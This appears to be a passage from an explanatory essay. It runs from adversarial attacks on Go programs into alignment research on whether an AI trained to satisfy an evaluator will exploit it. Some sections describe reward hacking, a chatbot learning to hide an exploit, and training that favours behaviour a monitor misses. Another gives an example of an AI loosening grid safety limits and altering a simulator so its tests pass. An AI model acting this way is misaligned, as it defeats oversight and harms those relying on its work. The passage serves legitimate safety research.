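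The attack took a lot of compute this time, with 409 GPU-days to retrain the attacker compared with 563 for the transformer itself. But the result shows that replacing the convolutional network is not enough to prevent the attack. Board size alone does not explain the weakness, because the transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, giving White an 80% chance in a position that Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White correctly fell to 2%.

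Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found that network design can affect how vulnerable a Go program is to the cyclic attack. They trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players, one convolutional and the other combining convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%.

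That is a large improvement against a fixed attack, but the attacker was not retrained. The original attacker also failed completely against KataGo's hand-made positions, and retraining was enough to make it effective again. The mixed network may be better at recognising rings in general, or only the particular rings that this attacker makes.

### Does self-play leave too little variety?

Convolutional networks are not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining one. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side has learned to attack a ring, neither learns to defend one, and millions more games may not help. In their experiments, as the transformer grew stronger, it became more vulnerable to the original attacker.

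One of the transformer's games against professionals supports this explanation. The transformer lost after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developer fixed by adding positions from that opening to the training games. Self-play alone had evidently not explored the opening well enough.

Ju and colleagues' convolutional network, however, learned from human games without any self-play and was still easy to fool, so self-play is not necessary for the weakness. The rarity of large rings under attack would explain both results better. Such rings are probably rare in human games as well as in self-play, so neither kind of training teaches a network much about them.

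Too few examples cannot fully explain the failures, though, because the defenders in the nine rounds saw a great many rings and still failed on new variations. Tseng and colleagues therefore attribute the failures partly to poor generalisation. They suggest finding more efficient ways to generate varied attacks, or training against a population of different opponents. Another option is to keep updating the defender while an attacker is learning to beat it. Training a program with KataGo's network design against a population would test the self-play explanation most directly, but they did not do this.

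### Newer networks

KataGo has become considerably stronger since these experiments. Its training log records a larger type of network in May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack, and a still larger one in April 2026, which now has the highest reliable rating. KataGo has also released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports stronger analysis at almost the same speed and fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

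Neither source reports a test against cyclic attacks. Fewer mistakes in complicated fights could make rings harder to exploit, but the earlier networks were vulnerable despite being superhuman in ordinary games. Testing whether the weakness has gone would require retraining an attacker against the new networks. Even a failed attack would be inconclusive, because the original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

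## Whether AI can be aligned by having it satisfy an evaluator

KataGo lost to weak attackers because its network misjudged certain positions. A similar weakness would matter much more in a network that people relied on to judge an AI's plans. In many proposals for aligning AI, or getting it to pursue what people want, a capable AI searches for plans or answers and an evaluator rates them. The evaluator may be a reward model, a person, or a person with AI assistants. Proponents hope that judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so that people can safely use an AI that plans better than they do.

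### Helper models and the systems they train

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave and colleagues (2023) distinguish the "main system", which is the AI people want to use, from the "helpers", which are models that help to train or check it. They know of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that has withstood a well-resourced attack, so they expect helpers to have exploitable weaknesses too. If a helper's approval is the training signal, training rewards any output that earns approval, including outputs that exploit the helper's weaknesses. Training can find these weaknesses by trial and error, even if the main system doesn't intend to exploit them.

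The risk depends on how well the main system can exploit the helper and how much it gains by doing so. Gleave and colleagues rated both for five methods and describe the ratings as subjective.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
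| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reinforcement learning gets a high risk rating because it maximises the helper's score directly. In scalable oversight, AI assistants help people judge work they could not judge alone. The assistants may stop the main system from fooling a person, but they can't catch an answer that fools both the person and the assistants.

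Imitation is safer than training a system to satisfy an evaluator, because the system is rewarded only for matching recorded human behaviour. The closest thing to reward hacking is overfitting to the recordings, which is fairly harmless. But a system that only imitates people will not do much better than they do.

Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to get past that limit. A model that imitates people answers a hard question by asking copies of itself to answer parts of it, and developers then train a new model to imitate the combined result. Training gives the model no incentive to ask its copies questions that would make them fail. But it has good information about its own weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread to every answer that depends on it.

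Auditing tools check a system without providing its training signal, so training does little to teach the system to fool them. If developers use the results to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings, they still select to some extent for systems that fool the tools. More generally, training a system against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because training favours bad behaviour that the monitor misses as well as real improvements.

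Gao and colleagues measured a decline in chatbot quality, which supports the high rating for reward models, although the answers became worse rather than dangerous. The other ratings are based mostly on reasoning about incentives.

Gleave and colleagues also estimated when researchers will solve the underlying problem of robustness. They gave a 20% chance that this happens before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as profoundly as the industrial revolution did, a 45% chance that it happens afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never does. Their standard for a solution is low. It requires only that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, so an AI that others could trick into giving up 10% more in a trade would still meet it. Because they doubt a solution will come in time, they favour research on alignment methods that work even when the helpers are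 exploitable.

### Correcting the evaluator during training

One reply is that a reward model only has to be right about the answers the chatbot currently gives, and people can keep labelling those answers as they change. On this view, a fragile reward model just means developers need more labels. The chatbot is also the final product, so any remaining weaknesses in the reward model don't matter if the chatbot never learned to exploit them.

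This reply is convincing for today's chatbots, where regular relabelling has worked reasonably well. Whether it extends to much more capable systems depends on how far each correction generalises. A few rounds may be enough if marking down one pointless list makes the reward model score all pointless lists lower, but if every variation needs its own correction, the labels will run out before all the variations are corrected. The Go experiments are discouraging because defenders had to learn nearly every variation of the cyclic attack separately.

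The timing of corrections also matters, because a chatbot that earns rewards from an exploit for a while may learn to hide it instead of giving it up when the labels change. Developers could guard against this by saving a copy of the chatbot before each round of training. After the round, people would label the new answers, and developers would retrain the reward model, return to the saved copy and repeat the round with the corrected scores. The chatbot they keep would never have earned a reward for an exploit that the labellers caught. This would require more labels and computing power.

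### An AI that wants high ratings

A more radical argument concerns what the finished AI wants, rather than how developers train it. It applies to an AI that plans by looking for whatever an evaluator would rate highest, even if the evaluator is only a calculation inside the AI:

1. An AI that cares only about ratings, and can consider every possible plan, will choose the plan with the highest rating.
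2. Any evaluator that people can build will greatly overrate some plans.
3. With enough plans to choose from, the highest rating will go to one of those overrated plans.

The AI will therefore choose a plan that fools the evaluator. Supporters of the argument conclude that designers should instead build an AI that cares about the outcome itself.

The difference is like that between a gardener who wants healthy trees and one who wants the owner's inspection to go well. While both are beginners, they do much the same work. As they become more skilled, the second gardener may discover that green paint impresses the owner more than pruning does. The first may also misjudge a tree's health, but has no reason to seek out such mistakes.

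The number of plans makes the second premise hard to avoid. If a plan has 100 steps with ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans, so an evaluator that badly overrated only one in 10⁵⁰ would still badly overrate 10⁵⁰ plans. Simplifying the goal doesn't solve this, because a plan to plant a few flowers can mislead an evaluator as easily as a plan to cure a disease. An evaluator that approved just one plan, written in advance, would be safe, but the designer would already need to know what to do.

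The third premise is less certain. As in the job interview example, the best-rated option can be very good if large errors are rare enough compared with large real differences in quality. The argument holds only if the worst overestimates exceed the real advantage of the best plans. That seems plausible when plans can include manipulating or confusing the evaluator, but it doesn't follow from the number of plans alone.

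### Whether holding values avoids the problem

The strongest objection to giving an AI good values of its own, instead of having it satisfy an evaluator, is that developers would presumably instil those values through training, where they again have to judge behaviour. Suppose a garden's owner praises an apprentice whenever the leaves look green. The apprentice may come to value green leaves rather than healthy trees, and will then pursue green leaves with increasing skill. In the same way, an evaluator's errors can become errors in the AI's values, and a capable AI will act on those as effectively as it would on the intended values.

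Supporters of the argument answer that values don't have to be perfect. Someone who cares slightly too much about apple trees will still look after an orchard, whereas a search for the highest-rated plan can fail because the evaluator badly overrates a single plan. An evaluator used only in training also has to judge only the behaviour that occurs there, while one that an AI keeps trying to satisfy after training has to judge every plan the AI considers. This favours giving an AI values, but only if those values still lead to good behaviour in new situations, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

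Another objection is that any agent that plans must evaluate its plans. The gardener who loves trees still imagines several ways to treat a disease and picks the one that seems best. Supporters of the argument accept this but distinguish between using an estimate to choose a plan and aiming for a high one. The gardener wants the estimate to be accurate, and so has reason to check again when a treatment looks suspiciously good.

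That distinction is real, but it protects people less than it seems to, because the AI may favour an idea that its designer would consider an error. An AI that values forests might decide that a detailed simulation of a forest counts as one and takes far fewer resources to maintain. It would see no error to correct, because it can only judge the simulation by its own idea of a forest.

### Searching less and evaluating better

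Real agents don't consider every plan. If someone compares three plans, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with equal spread, they overrate the plan they pick by at most 0.85 standard deviations on average. With a million plans, that limit rises to 4.86. Restricting the search therefore limits the damage, as a quantilizer does by choosing at random among highly rated options.

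But a short list of plans can still be the result of a long search. If an AI has learned to produce three plans that evaluators like, most of the selection already happened during training. Limits on search may also be hard to maintain under competition, since an AI that considers more options may outperform one that considers fewer. Supporters of restricted search reply that considering every option wastes effort, because the AI then has to protect itself against plans that only seem good.

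The evaluator could also improve alongside the AI. It could see the reasoning behind a plan, which would make it easier to spot a harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking step. It could reject anything it did not understand, and any plan that made the AI more capable without strengthening the evaluator to match. Such an evaluator could still have errors, as long as the current AI could not find them.

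Critics of this approach point out that judging a plan is easier than inventing one only if the plan's author is not trying to mislead the judge. A clever AI that knows how the evaluator works can look for plans that the evaluator wrongly believes it understands. The Go results show that greater skill is not enough to protect against this kind of search. But the attackers trained against frozen copies of KataGo, so the results don't show that an evaluator must fail when it can keep learning during the attack.

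### Whether safety has to withstand an adversary

Some people question whether an AI's safety should have to withstand an adversary. They argue that if an AI is trying to get around its own safeguards, its designers have already made a serious mistake, and stronger safeguards will only hide it. Public chatbots are an exception, because some of their users try to make them misbehave. For an AI that works alone, it is less clear where an adversary would come from.

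An AI's own search can lead it to exploit an evaluator's errors without any ill will. A program that imagines many futures and acts on the one with the highest predicted value will tend to pick futures whose value it has overestimated. A learned agent may not work this way, because training strengthens the ways of thinking that led to success. An AI that learned to grow trees may think mainly about soil and water, and never about loopholes in its idea of a tree. But a good general planner may notice a loophole if new circumstances make one easy to reach, even if training never did.

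Requiring a safety property to hold for every conceivable input therefore seems too strong. The property needs to hold against the searches that users, training and the AI itself will carry out. An evaluator faces very little optimisation pressure when it compares three plans written by honest people, but a great deal when its scores guide millions of training updates.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to improve

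In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true reward. They proved that if an AI can use any policy, including ones that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score.

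A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the weight vectors for the true reward and the proxy point in different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other.

Suppose an AI divides its time between three tasks, whose value per hour is as follows:

| Task | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
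| B | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The proxy ranks the tasks correctly, but if an AI switches from spending all its time on B to spending 45% on A and 55% on C, its proxy score rises from 1.5 to 1.9 while the true value falls from 2 to 1.9. This could not happen if the AI had to spend all its time on one task. Skalse and colleagues likewise found that safe proxies are possible in more cases when the AI has only a finite set of policies.

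A hackable proxy may do no harm in practice. In this example, an AI that fully maximised the proxy would spend all its time on A, which is also the best choice by the true measure. The theorem shows that we can't guarantee every improvement in the proxy is safe, but it doesn't show which choice a search will settle on.

### When the evaluator leaves something out

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when a search optimises an objective that omits some of the things people care about. Their main theorem, as Neth restates it, assumes that every feature of the world requires resources and that the proxy always rises with the features it measures. Under these assumptions, a search that reaches the highest possible proxy score will have driven every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

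If an AI has achieved the highest possible proxy score, every omitted feature must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the AI could reduce an omitted feature slightly without affecting the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a measured feature and raise the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell went on to argue that the true objective eventually falls as a result. Neth objects that their theorem guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall low enough. The theorem's main condition excludes any true objective that has a worst possible value, which is strange because optimising a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

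Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then always leaves things worse than they are now. In Neth's model of happiness and beauty, the proxy counts only happiness, and maximising it gives a total of about 4.25. The condition holds if both features start at 3, for a total of 6, but not if both start at 2, for a total of 4.

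The same model shows when measuring the true objective is worthwhile. The best possible world scores 6.64, about 2.4 more than the world reached by maximising happiness alone. The designer should find and use the true objective if doing so lowers the score by less than that difference.

These results are a warning about AI that acts on a large scale, because an evaluator will almost certainly omit something. But they describe where a search ends up when it has complete control over how resources are used, and they don't show how soon the harm begins.

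### Stopping in time

Neth suggests watching whether things are getting better or worse overall and stopping when they get worse. This requires much less than measuring the true objective precisely, but people may notice the harm only after a delay, or may not know what caused it. A capable AI would also have to let people switch it off.

Jacek Karwowski and colleagues found a rule for when to stop reinforcement learning that doesn't require observing the true reward. The rule treats the proxy and the true reward as directions. The search first moves in the proxy's direction, which improves both if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. When the search reaches a limit on what is possible, it has to turn and move along that limit. If the designer knows that the true reward is at most θ degrees away from the proxy, the true reward is guaranteed to rise until the path has turned 90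 − θ degrees from the proxy's direction, so the rule stops the search at that point.

The same geometry applies to the happiness model. The true objective counts happiness and beauty equally, so it lies 45 degrees from the proxy. Starting with both at 2, the search raises happiness to 4 before the resources run out. More happiness would then require less beauty, which turns the path by 76 degrees. The rule stops the search there, when happiness and beauty total 6. If the search continued, the total would fall to 4.25.

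The guarantee depends on how well the designer can estimate the angle. If the designer knows only that the angle is below 80 degrees, the search has to stop once the path has turned by 10 degrees, which may rule out most of the possible improvement. If the estimate is too low, the search may continue after the true reward has begun to fall. The angle is easy to calculate in a small model, but nobody knows how to measure it for an AI that makes plans in the real world.

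### How much a safe objective would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the most pessimistic of these results. It studies consequentialist objectives, which reward an AI for outcomes rather than for its actions. A designer can use one to reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the AI may choose methods that the designer would never have accepted.

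One paper defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance of two robots that are ignorant in different ways. A robot with an untrained network falls over and does nothing, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective rearranges the world to suit it, which is probably disastrous. The danger therefore comes from competence. In one of the paper's examples, an AI manages the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

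A designer can forbid any particular trick after discovering it, but there may be too many to list. Marklund and colleagues express this as a minimum amount of information that a safe objective must contain about what the designer wants:

information ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here a is the average chance, across the environments a capable AI might face, that it could bring about the most attainable outcome. D is a KL divergence that compares the safety threshold with the performance expected from a random objective. It grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer.

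The factor 1/a appears because the designer fixes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the objective has to pick out a good outcome for about a million different situations.

The size of this minimum depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, a random objective gives 0.01, and a is one in a billion. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which is small compared with modern training datasets. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that millions or billions of outcomes might be needed. For D to reach one terabyte, the value from a random objective would have to be about one divided by a number with nearly five trillion digits. That is conceivable if almost every rearrangement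 of the world is worthless, but it is an assumption.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into categories whose members are all equally good. They argue that the minimum stays large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. Their argument seems doubtful for broad categories. An AI might be unable to produce one exact history of a power grid but still have many ways to keep the grid running safely. If a capable AI could achieve some outcome in such a category in half of all environments, the factor 1/a would be at most 2.

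They also prove a more encouraging theorem, that even an objective containing very little information can improve on doing nothing useful if the AI optimises it gently enough. The proof shows that such an objective and a suitable level of optimisation pressure exist, but not how to find them or how large the improvement would be.

The pessimistic result applies only to objectives that the designer fixes in advance. It doesn't cover an evaluator that people keep correcting as they see what the AI does, and Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of continual learning as a possible remedy. They also leave open what happens when developers stop training early and then deploy the system without further changes, as they often do today. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising anything, but it may still behave as if it were.
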